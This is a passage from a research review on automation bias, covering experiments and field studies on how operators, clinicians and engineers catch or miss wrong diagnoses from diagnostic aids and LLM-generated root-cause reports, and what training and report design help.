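### Whether meeting a failure makes people check

Half of the 88 students received a false diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session, before the critical false diagnosis at the end. Of these 44, 2 (5%) followed the critical diagnosis, compared with 9 (20%) of the 44 who had not already seen the aid fail. The difference is statistically significant by the usual test, but it would not be if one more student who had seen the aid fail had followed the critical diagnosis.

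The early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust. Participants periodically rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. Among those in the longer sessions, trust dropped sharply after the early false diagnosis and recovered only after the aid had been right about 20 times. Even after their trust recovered, these participants opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for those who had not seen a failure. Asking engineers how much they trust an AI may therefore reveal little about how carefully they check it.

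The experiment found no evidence that a longer run of correct diagnoses made students more likely to follow a false one. Among the students who had not seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the false diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. These numbers are too small to show that a longer run helps, and a run of 20 is short compared with a year's use in a plant.

In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some participants met false diagnoses from a diagnostic aid during training, while the rest only heard that the aid could fail. Those who had met false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. When the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis, 21% of the participants followed it, according to Manzey and colleagues.

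*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) analysed the results of 23 students in an experiment on a different kind of failure, in which the aid raises no alarm for a fault. During training, one group's aid missed two of ten faults. The other group's aid was perfectly reliable, but these students were warned that failures might occur. In the test that followed, the aid detected and correctly diagnosed nine faults, then missed the tenth. The training worked well for missed alarms, since only 18% of the students who had met them before failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned.

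Training with an unreliable aid had no effect on how people treated diagnoses. Both groups opened only about 60% of the readings relevant to checking them, and 74% of all participants followed a false diagnosis at the end of the session. By then the aid had missed two alarms during the test, so even the group trained with a reliable aid had recently seen it fail. Participants apparently learned that the aid could miss a fault, but not that it could misdiagnose one.

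Another research team found much the same when it tested 45 people on a similar simulated plant a week after training. Participants who had trained with missed alarms showed very high automation bias when they received a wrong diagnosis. If this applies to LLMs, an engineer who once caught an AI citing a nonexistent log entry may check citations carefully from then on but still not consider other causes.

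The share of people who checked everything and still followed the aid varies widely between the experiments.

| Experiment | People shown the false diagnosis | Followed it | Followers who had opened every reading they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 11 | 5 (45%) |

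The students in the 2008 experiment checked much less than participants in the later experiments, so most of their errors came from readings they never opened. Students who later followed the false diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 89% for those who caught it. In the later experiments, nearly all participants opened nearly all the readings, and their errors were more often errors of attention. The comparison is approximate because the later experiments used a revised simulation and counted only the strictly necessary readings. Still, it suggests that requiring reviewers to open more records would help teams that skip them but do little for teams that already open them all.

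In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The AutoCAMS experiments are consistent with the claim about instructions. The researchers warned every aided participant that the aid could be wrong, and many followed it anyway. This shows that a warning is not enough, but the experiments had no unwarned group, so they don't show whether it helped.

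The claim about training holds only if "prevented" means eliminated. Two of the 44 students who had already met a false diagnosis still followed the next one, compared with nine students without that experience. A fairer summary is that experience of false diagnoses reduces the bias without removing it, at least for the next few hours. Experience of other kinds of failure probably would not bring the same benefit.

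### Wrong advice and no advice

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared two ways a diagnostic aid can fail, using another simulated process plant. The aid was right every time until participants had come to depend on it. Then, without warning, it either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. People whose aid disappeared took longer and became somewhat less accurate, but a wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more.

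This makes sense because when an aid disappears, the operator at least knows that the diagnosis is up to her. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when its confidence is low. An LLM could do this by reporting that the records cannot distinguish a bad bearing from a blocked strainer, which would prompt the engineer to look for more evidence. This helps only if the AI's confidence is informative. In the benchmark tests by Riddell and colleagues, the models' ranking of their own answers seemed to be uninformative on the harder of the two systems.

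Professional pilots also made worse decisions with a wrong aid than with none. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on in-flight icing, which calls for different responses depending on whether the wing or the tailplane is affected. One aid told the pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when they were right. When the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse mainly because they followed the advice even though the way the aircraft felt contradicted it. Their decisions suffered more when the wrong aid was the one that recommended actions.

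The first AutoCAMS experiment found no such pattern across its three aids, but with 14 people in each group it could easily have missed one. An engineer can reasonably treat a report that ends with "replace the bearing" as riskier than one that ends with "the bearing is probably failing", because the first could lead her to move straight to a repair.

### Tired operators

Radpour's calculation about laboratory hazards assumed that a tired reviewer lets more errors through. The Berlin laboratory tested this assumption on AutoCAMS with 32 engineering students. Each student took part in one session during the day and another between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The false diagnosis came near the end of each student's second session, which was during the day for 16 students and at night for the other 16.

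By day, 7 of the 16 students followed the wrong diagnosis, but at night only 1 did. The students also checked more when they were tired, opening 97% of the necessary readings at night and 92% by day, and they took about three seconds longer over each diagnosis. The researchers think the students knew they were impaired and compensated by taking more care. This took more effort, by the students' own report, and they responded more slowly to the icon that served as a side task. Students whose aid had carried out repairs also had more trouble returning to manual work at night.

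The experiment shows that vigilance is partly a matter of choice, since the same sort of students with the same training caught far more wrong diagnoses when they had a reason to distrust themselves. This does not mean engineers should review AI reports at four in the morning. The students worked a single unusual night, knew researchers were watching, and had nothing more important to do than diagnose faults. A technician in her fourth week of night shifts may have stopped compensating for tiredness.

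The daytime errors in this experiment came largely from incomplete checks. The seven participants who followed the false diagnosis had opened, on average, about 62% of the readings needed to check it, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. Checking had also declined during the session among the seven, but not among the nine.

### Professionals, and advice from language models

Recent experiments with professionals come mostly from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who use AI for diagnosis. One of them, by Dratsch and colleagues, tested whether experience protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look, each with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The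 first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the right rating when the advice was wrong, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Experience seems to have helped them resist wrong advice, since the three experience groups did about equally well when the advice was right. A plant that assigns AI reports to its newest engineers because reviewing looks easier than diagnosing would be giving the job to the people most likely to miss an error.

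These figures measure how often radiologists chose the correct rating, not how often they caught a wrong suggestion. A radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion and then chose another wrong rating would count as a failure. The drop is probably bigger than it would be in a comparison with radiologists working alone, because correct suggestions help people get the answer right. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which Sánchez notes is far more than in systems that hospitals use.

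An AI can also mislead by leaving something out. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and its cases were chosen to contain many AI errors. In the pump example, the AI's report might list three possible causes and omit the strainer, which the engineer might have thought of herself if she had worked without the list. Siddique's model is based on the same assumption about hazard lists.

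For LLMs, the most direct evidence in Sánchez's review is a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult an LLM's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course therefore did not fully protect them from the errors, but because every participant took it, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

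People also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. Some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not measure which. So a company cannot assume that its engineers' main weakness is trusting the AI too readily. It has to measure how often they reject correct diagnoses as well as how often they miss errors. AutoCAMS measures both automatically, but most medical trials do not.

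The problem may also not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The Kegworth commander similarly accepted his colleague's word about which engine was failing. If people defer to any confident source, replacing the AI with a senior engineer's opinion would not solve the problem, and the useful remedy would be to check the evidence regardless of who or what proposes the cause.

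In the AutoCAMS experiments, checking a diagnosis took a few clicks and less than half a minute, but 43% of the aided participants in the first experiment still followed the false diagnosis. These results suggest that making a diagnosis easy to check isn't sufficient. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps most where a person can easily check its output, which seems plausible. A radiologist can look at the spot that the software has marked, but checking a complex diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one.

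### From the simulator to a plant

AutoCAMS participants had some advantages over an engineer who reviews a real report. The evidence they needed was always available and always settled the question, and they had just learned which readings to open. In the pump example, by contrast, the decisive inlet pressure was on a separate recorder that the AI had never searched. But an engineer investigating a past failure may have weeks, and she doesn't have to click on an icon twice a minute as the participants did. Nobody knows which set of differences matters more, so a plant's risk calculation should not treat the 57% catch rate as a measurement of its own engineers.

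The use of students is probably a smaller problem. They were studying engineering and had shown they could do the task, and Manzey and colleagues consider them fairly similar to the people who operate such systems. The results for pilots and radiologists also make it unlikely that professionals are immune. But students have no career at stake. An engineer who would have to explain a wrong repair to an accident inquiry might check more carefully, but she might also be more reluctant to overrule the machine, as Woods predicted.

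Most of these experiments gave each person only one or two false diagnoses, which is enough to measure a group's catch rate but reveals little about individuals. A rate of 57% could mean that everyone has a 57% chance of catching any given error, or that 57% of people catch every error and the rest catch none. In the second case, a manager could test her engineers and assign the reviews to those who catch errors. Distinguishing these cases would require giving each person many false diagnoses, but people who keep seeing an aid fail will start to distrust it, and the researchers would then be studying how people treat an unreliable system.

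The experiments are also short. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose the ability to diagnose faults if a machine did it for them. After two hours with an aid, the AutoCAMS students were as accurate as before when they went back to diagnosing by hand, and somewhat faster. This result doesn't show whether longer use would weaken their skill. Sánchez reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI that points out such growths, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. Differences between the patients in the two periods might explain some or all of the fall.

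Feedback may be the most important difference between these experiments and engineers' work. When an AutoCAMS participant ordered the wrong repair, the light was still red a minute later. An engineer who approves a wrong root cause rarely gets feedback that quickly. In the experiment with 88 students, those who had already encountered one false diagnosis were less likely to follow the next. Engineers will seldom get that experience from ordinary work with a fairly accurate AI, so somebody has to show them past reports that turned out to be wrong or plant false ones in their training.

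## Experiments on training, explanations and deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Seeing an aid fail gives people a reason to check its next diagnosis, but it doesn't teach them which readings to look at or how to think of a cause the aid left out. Psychologists have tested ways of teaching these fault-finding skills since the 1970s. In most of these experiments, people diagnosed faults without a machine's answer to judge, so the results apply only indirectly to a reviewer's job.

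### Teaching people to find unfamiliar faults

Faults that trainees have already practised are a poor test, because they can memorise what a stuck valve looks like on a control panel. Reviewers of AI diagnoses mainly need help with unfamiliar faults, which the AI is probably also most likely to get wrong.

Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan compared three training methods in *Diagnosis of plant failures from a control panel* (1977). One group of trainees practised with no background, another was first told how the plant worked, and a third learned rules for diagnosis. The groups did about equally well on faults they had practised. On new faults, the rules group did best, and being told how the plant worked gave no advantage over practice alone. *A Fault-Finding Training Programme for Continuous Plant Operators* (Marshall and Shepherd, 1981) describes a course for recognising breakdowns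 from control-room instruments. Marshall and Shepherd thought the course would also suit power stations and oil refineries.

*Training process control skills* (Shepherd, 1992) describes such rules. A plant usually needs between five and ten. The "location" rule is to find where the disturbance begins. In an unpressurised plant without recycling loops, symptoms spread downstream, so the trainee concentrates on the abnormal reading furthest upstream. Another rule is to check whether the automatic controls in that area are working. If they are, a high level in a vessel and a low flow in the pipe leaving it indicate a blockage. In the pump case, the location rule would have led from the vibrating pump back to its inlet pressure and the strainer, if somebody had thought to look for an inlet gauge that was missing from the main log.

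Trainees practise each rule before they learn the next. The instructor hides every instrument and reveals a reading only when the trainee asks for it, which shows whether the trainee is following the rules or recognising a familiar pattern of readings. Shepherd claims that the rules carry over to new faults and pattern recognition does not, but gives no data. The hidden-instrument method would suit reviewer training well because an AI report presents all its selected evidence at once, so a trainer can't tell whether the reader would have asked for a particular reading, such as the inlet pressure.

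Explaining how a plant works sometimes prepares trainees better than teaching them diagnostic rules. In an experiment with simulated chemical plants, trainees who had learned a "technical story" did better on new faults of a familiar category than those who had learned rules. Both groups did well when they moved to a second plant with the same components in a different layout. The two kinds of training probably overlap a lot, since a good account of a plant may contain the rules implicitly and a good set of rules teaches something about the plant. Neither group could solve new faults of an unfamiliar category, and this failure matters more for safety than the difference between the groups.

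The Nordic Liaison Committee for Atomic Energy's *Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants* (1986) distinguishes two ways of searching for a fault. In a symptomatic search, the operator compares the readings with the patterns that known faults produce. This can identify a familiar fault at once, but it needs a pattern to match, and several simultaneous faults can disrupt it. In a topographic search, the operator works through a map of the plant, judging each part normal or abnormal, to narrow down the area that contains the fault. This takes many more readings and makes no use of past faults. But the operator only needs to know how the plant normally runs, so unknown and multiple faults disrupt the search less.

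An LLM trained on text about thousands of failed bearings seems well suited to symptomatic search, which matches symptoms to known faults. A reviewer who does the same would be redundant in Woods's sense. She adds more if she traces the water's path from the tank through the valve and strainer to the pump, checking each point.

Operators who took the Nordic project's course in diagnostic rules were very satisfied with it, but their satisfaction is not evidence that they diagnosed faults any better. The project also drew its rules only from crews that diagnosed a fault correctly, but crews that misdiagnosed it may have followed the same rules.

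### How much the training helps, and what it costs

Listing rival causes is perhaps the skill a reviewer needs most, and people can learn it. Munley and Patrick (1997), in *Training and transfer of a structural fault-finding strategy*, used diagrams of five chemical plants to teach trainees how the effects of a failure spread through a plant. The trainees also learned to work back from a set of symptoms to every component that could have caused them. They left out fewer possible causes and included fewer impossible ones than a control group did. The advantage held on plants they knew, on new plants with familiar features and on plants that combined those features in new ways.

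However, the same training did not make the trainees more accurate at finding the actual fault, although it did improve their choice of instrument readings beforehand. Munley and Patrick suggest that the strategy helps at the start of a diagnosis and that the later stages need other knowledge. A reviewer might benefit more than the trainees did, because noticing that the strainer also fits the symptoms is enough to stop her from accepting the bearing as the cause. This is a guess, since the trainees had no proposed diagnosis to challenge.

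Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues (2008) measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of rule training in *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*. Their participants were 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies, aged 16 to 22, who worked on CAMS, a forerunner of the AutoCAMS simulation. Everyone learned the standard procedures in about four hours. One group spent 25 minutes of that time on six general rules, such as "Beware confusing one fault state with another!", while the other heard how the European space programme recruits astronauts. The test a week later included three practised faults, three new ones and two complex ones that nobody could repair.

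| | Taught the rules | Not taught the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses, practised faults | 30% | 48% |
| Wrong diagnoses, new faults | 44% | 58% |
| Failures to control the system, new faults | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Failures to control the system, complex faults | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| Fatigue, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 54 | 37 |

On average, the rules prevented about one wrong diagnosis per person over the six repairable faults. With so few people, the true number could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly two. The rules group scored no better on a test of how the system worked, so the rules seem to have changed how people searched for faults rather than what they knew about the system.

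The same people were more tired and controlled the system worse during new and complex faults. Sauer and colleagues suggest that the diagnostic rules encouraged reflection while the control rules encouraged quick action, and that trainees found it hard to do both. A plant could reduce this conflict by not asking operators to review the AI's diagnosis while they are keeping the cooling running.

Two features of the design make the result look better than it might be in a plant. The rules were displayed throughout the test on a card beside each screen, three posters and a projected slide, so nobody had to remember them. The control group also spent its 25 minutes on something useless, and the researchers acknowledge that extra practice in that time might have helped too. Even with the rules in view, the trainees got almost half of the new faults wrong.

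An earlier experiment, on finding faults in networks of connected logic units, used a computer to give people feedback on how efficient their tests were and which of their diagnoses the available evidence did not justify. The training made people's tests more efficient, especially when they had already learned search strategies, but wrong diagnoses were harder to reduce. The effects of learning strategies without the computer's feedback seemed likely to fade. An LLM could give similar feedback. If an engineer typed "bearing", it could list the evidence that fitted the strainer equally well, so that she would receive criticism of her own diagnosis rather than being asked to criticise the LLM's.

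Some people are much better than others at finding new faults. *Strategies and tactics in fault diagnosis* (1988) reports two experiments in which the way novices searched predicted their success better than a measure of how reflective they were. This gives some reason to doubt that careful people make the best reviewers. The result is a correlation, but it is encouraging for training because search methods are easier to teach than temperament.

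People who are skilled at finding faults can still accept a wrong diagnosis. Many AutoCAMS students followed a false diagnosis even though they had passed a test on every procedure. But lectures on bias are unlikely to replace knowledge of the plant. Sánchez concludes from medical research that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results.

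### When an explanation helps

Most AI reports explain the diagnosis. The explanation might help an engineer find a mistake, or it might make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2024) argued that explanations improve a decision only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer, and pointed out that most don't.

Explanations differ in how much they help a user check an AI's answer. If an AI only names the exit to a maze, the user has to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI draws the route, the user can check it much more quickly by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. A paragraph on how mazes work would make the answer sound better informed but wouldn't save the user any work.

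In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues tested when explanations make people less likely to follow an AI's wrong answers. Across five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Earlier studies had often found that explanations made no difference. Here, explanations helped when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow, because checking the AI's answer then took much less effort than solving the maze. People also followed fewer wrong answers when they could earn more by being right. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and that many explanations fail because they don't reduce that effort enough.

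For the pump, an engineer can check "vibration reached 9 mm/s at 02:14, pump log, sensor 3" in about a minute because it identifies the log entry. "Worn bearings commonly cause elevated vibration" may be true, but it doesn't cite a record the engineer can check.

Medical trials fit the argument loosely. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, software marked suspected growths on the screen for the doctor to examine. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. But access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to physicians working through complex written cases. A mark on an image is easier to check than a list of possible diseases, but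 the trials differ in so many other ways that they can't show that this was the reason. The radiologists who accepted made-up ratings had the mammogram in front of them the whole time, but it was still hard to judge.

RCA also differs from a maze in how much an explanation can prove. A drawn route that crosses no walls proves the answer to a maze, but a cited vibration reading proves only that the pump vibrated. The engineer can confirm every citation in the report without learning anything about the strainer. An explanation makes it easier to check what the AI included, but not what it left out. To help with omissions, a report would have to list the instruments the AI had no access to and the causes it considered and dropped, preferably with the reading that ruled out each one.

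### Which comes first, the engineer's diagnosis or the AI's

Usually, the AI gives its answer and the engineer then reviews it. This order is the fastest if the answer is right, but it means the engineer has a cause in mind before she has looked at the evidence.

An engineer could diagnose the failure herself before seeing the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a version of this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. Taken together, these three designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.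 A plant that chooses a system by asking its engineers which they prefer could therefore end up with the one that makes them least likely to catch an error.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025), a more recent trial, found little difference between showing clinicians the AI's opinion first and having them give their own first. The 70 clinicians worked on written diagnostic cases. In both groups, the AI then showed where the two opinions agreed and disagreed.

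| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources, no AI | 75% |
| Clinician's opinion first | 82% |
| AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than clinicians using conventional resources, which suggests that the written comparison may matter more than whether the clinician or the AI goes first, although the trial did not test the comparison separately. The AI scored 90%, so most of the available benefit came from accepting good advice, and a clinician who copied every answer would have beaten both groups. The scores are therefore poor evidence of how often people catch an AI's mistakes. The meal experiment is more relevant to a reviewer because it looked specifically at wrong suggestions, even though its task is much further from engineering.

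Miller proposed a third arrangement, "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The engineer names possible causes, and the machine gives the evidence for and against each one without recommending any. Le, Miller and colleagues tested this in *Towards the New XAI* (2024) by having people judge house prices. Compared with a recommendation, the evidence alone made people more accurate and less likely to follow a wrong answer, but slightly more likely to miss the benefit of a right one. In a plant, that would mean a higher catch rate and a somewhat higher false rejection rate.

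Their system measured each piece of evidence by its weight:

weight of evidence = log(chance of the evidence if the cause is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

A positive weight supports the cause, a negative one counts against it, and a weight near zero means the evidence hardly matters. With the likelihoods from the pump example, the vibration favours the bearing over the other two causes by only about 1.4 to 1, while the fall in inlet pressure counts against the bearing by about 17 to 1. Displaying both figures would make it obvious that the vibration, the AI's main evidence, only weakly supports the bearing as the cause.

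But evaluative AI needs someone to supply the likelihoods, and the display would look equally authoritative if they were wrong. The engineer also has to think of the strainer before she can ask about it, so she still needs the skill that Munley and Patrick taught. And the display can't include inlet pressure as evidence if nobody has connected that measurement to the system.

Diagnosing every failure twice would use up much of the time the AI was meant to save. As a quicker compromise, the engineer can read the alarm summary, write down two or three possible causes and the instrument reading that would distinguish between them, and only then open the AI's report. This takes a few minutes and leaves a record of what she thought before the AI influenced her. Sánchez describes a similar approach, "calibrated reliance", in which a clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the AI's output as one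 piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement. He offers it as a framework, not a tested method. Engineers could also become attached to their own first idea and start rejecting correct diagnoses.

### Whether unaided skill declines

Deciding first also gives engineers practice that Bainbridge thought they would otherwise lose. The best-known measurement of this kind of skill loss comes from a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025).

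Four centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths, and their doctors then used it for only some examinations. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before (795 examinations) to 22.4% in the three months after (648 examinations). With the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 examinations.

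The main objection is that the study had no comparison group of clinics that carried on without AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. For instance, the clinics were busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors in a hurry might find fewer growths whether or not they had ever used AI.

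Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. This kind of software has raised detection in randomised trials, so the second group of patients may have had fewer growths to find. Or the doctors' own searching may have worsened so much that the software couldn't make up for it. The study can't show which explanation is right.

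Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively. That change of habit might reverse faster than a loss of skill. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further study, which seems right.

In the clinic, a loss of this size might be acceptable as long as the AI works. Two randomised trials found that similar software increased the detection rate by 9 and 14 percentage points, more than the Polish doctors apparently lost. But a reviewer of AI diagnoses needs her unaided skill every time the AI is wrong, which can happen even when it is running normally.

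Engineers' reasoning may not decline with AI use at the same rate as doctors' visual search. A company with several plants could measure any decline by introducing the AI at half of them first. Every few months, engineers at all the plants would diagnose the same past failures without AI. If scores fell only at the plants with AI, a new shift pattern or a change in the company's equipment would be a much less plausible explanation.

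### Which skills to train

The evidence supports training in the following skills, but most of it comes from tasks quite different from reviewing an LLM's report, as the third column shows.

| Skill | Evidence that training helps | What the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Listing every part that could produce the symptoms | Munley and Patrick's trainees made fewer omissions, even on new plants | They became no more accurate at finding the actual fault |
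| Choosing readings that narrow the search | Improved by training in plant structure and in the logic networks | Whether better readings lead to more catches |
| Following general diagnostic rules | Fewer wrong diagnoses in Sauer and colleagues' test, including on new faults | Whether people remember the rules, and whether they work better than lessons on how the plant works |
| Expecting a false diagnosis | People who had met one followed fewer later | How long the effect lasts |

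Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer partly belongs in this table. It reduced errors in the meal experiment, but the instruction to do so was built into the software, and the participants were not engineers.

There are good arguments for other skills that these experiments didn't test directly, such as looking for records the AI never had, finding evidence that doesn't depend on the sensor the AI used, and writing down the value that would count against a diagnosis before opening the log. The Nordic Liaison Committee for Atomic Energy also recommended training operators to explain their reasoning aloud, because crews had trouble communicating in complex and critical situations.

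A plant could test some of these skills itself by giving 40 engineers the same ten old reports, five correct and five wrong, and asking half of the engineers to write down their own suspected causes before opening each one. Comparing how often each group caught the wrong reports and rejected the correct ones would show whether writing down causes first was worth the few minutes it took.

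## Technicians and engineers observed at work with diagnostic tools

Researchers can run a trial with old failure reports because the cause of each failure is already known. Engineers at work have to gather the records themselves while other people wait for the equipment, and often nobody ever proves which diagnosis was right. Researchers can watch or question these engineers to learn how they use a diagnostic aid, but can rarely calculate what share of wrong diagnoses the engineers catch.

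### Technicians who supplied data to an expert system

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who troubleshot equipment with the help of an expert system. The system resembled the imaginary computer consultant that Woods had criticised two years earlier. It directed the investigation through a series of questions, which the technicians answered. Technicians pursued their own ideas about the fault separately, because the dialogue did not allow for them.

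*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) reports that this arrangement proved very brittle when anything complicated the job. The book lists four kinds of complication, which the table illustrates with invented examples from the pump.

| Complication | At the pump | What somebody has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A new situation | The pump is a new model that the rules don't cover | The questions assume a different design |
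| Special conditions | The standby pump is away for repair | A test that stops this pump would also stop the cooling |
| A mistake in following an instruction | The technician reads the gauge on the neighbouring pump | One answer doesn't fit the others |
| A bug in the machine | A rule contains the wrong pressure limit | The conclusion contradicts a reading on the panel |

A technician with her own idea of the fault can compare the machine's questions with it and notice when they stop making sense, while someone who only fetches readings may keep answering reasonable questions about the wrong pump. This is a good reason to expect technicians to do better when they take an active part. But Woods and colleagues describe a pattern without saying how often it occurs, so a plant can't use their account to estimate the size of the improvement.

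An LLM that reads the logs itself avoids some of these mistakes. But when a check requires turning a shaft or looking inside a strainer, the engineer is again supplying the data that the system requests.

Woods and colleagues also extend the argument about responsibility without authority, pointing out that people looking back at a failure may blame an engineer who rightly doubted the machine's diagnosis for then failing to solve the problem herself. A company that wants its engineers to reject bad diagnoses therefore has to accept "this is wrong, and I don't yet know what is right" as a proper result.

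Woods and colleagues summarise a study by Hirschhorn of a nuclear plant where, after the Three Mile Island accident, managers required workers to follow every written procedure word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other, so workers could be at fault for following one as well as for departing from it. Licensed staff could also face personal fines. Workers could ask for changes, but the process was slow, so they developed a "covert work system", which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

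No diagnostic aid was involved, but requiring engineers to follow an AI's recommended steps could have the same result. The record would show that everyone had followed the steps but omit the checks they really relied on. Managers who looked only at the record would conclude that the AI's instructions worked well.

Troubleshooting involves more than naming the cause. *Difficulties in Troubleshooting Automated Manufacturing Systems* (1990) examined how expert maintenance staff found faults in computer-controlled factories. It identified difficulties in collecting background information, testing hypotheses and attempting repairs, as well as in forming beliefs about the cause. An LLM can probably help most with the background information, but a technician who can't get permission to stop a machine for a test still can't test the AI's hypothesis.

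### Practitioners reading AI reports on failed tests

Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, tests its devices automatically every night. When a test fails, somebody has to work out whether the fault lies in the device's software, the test framework, the test environment or the way these interact. The evidence may be scattered across the logs of several devices. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) had an LLM, GPT-5.4, do this work and asked the company's practitioners what they thought of its reports. Although it covered test failures rather than accidents, the study is unusually close to a reviewer's job because the failures were real and the readers knew the equipment.

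The researchers built one version of the system in which a single AI agent did all the work, and another in which a coordinating agent divided the work among four specialised agents. Both versions could read the test records and device logs but not the source code. Each report included a root cause, a confidence value, evidence, reasoning steps, next steps, assumptions and limitations.

Jansson and colleagues chose four failures, using two to refine the system and two to evaluate it. Six practitioners, whose jobs ranged from developing the test framework to managing projects, each rated four reports, one from each version of the system for each of the two evaluation failures. They then discussed the reports for about 80 minutes.

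In the survey, practitioners rated the reports on correctness, reasoning, the realism of the proposed fix, clarity, usefulness and trust. The ratings were slightly positive overall but varied widely. For every quality except reasoning, the 24 ratings included both the lowest and the highest possible score. Median ratings were higher for the single agent's report on the first failure and for the multi-agent report on the second. The practitioners generally saw no systematic difference between the two versions.

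These ratings don't measure how well the practitioners would catch a wrong diagnosis. Nobody had independently established the true causes, so a high score for correctness means only that the practitioner found the diagnosis convincing. The practitioners also didn't have to approve a repair and deal with the consequences.

The researchers then ran each version 30 times on each failure, 120 runs in all, to see whether it kept reaching the same conclusion. An LLM grouped reports with similar conclusions, and the researchers measured consistency as the share of reports in the largest group. No human checked the grouping. The single agent was more consistent than the multi-agent version on both failures, and it was most consistent on the second, but its report on that failure received the most negative ratings of the four.

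This may be a coincidence, since there was only one rated report and six readers. But Jansson and colleagues point out that an AI can reach the same wrong conclusion every time, so an engineer shouldn't treat agreement between repeated runs as confirmation. For example, if a sensor had drifted, all 30 runs would be based on the same wrong readings.

The single agent took about 40 seconds per report, while the multi-agent version took about 130 seconds and cost roughly twice as much. The study doesn't show that the system saved any work, because nobody timed the practitioners doing the same analysis by hand, and reading and checking a report also takes time.

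### What the practitioners used and what they distrusted

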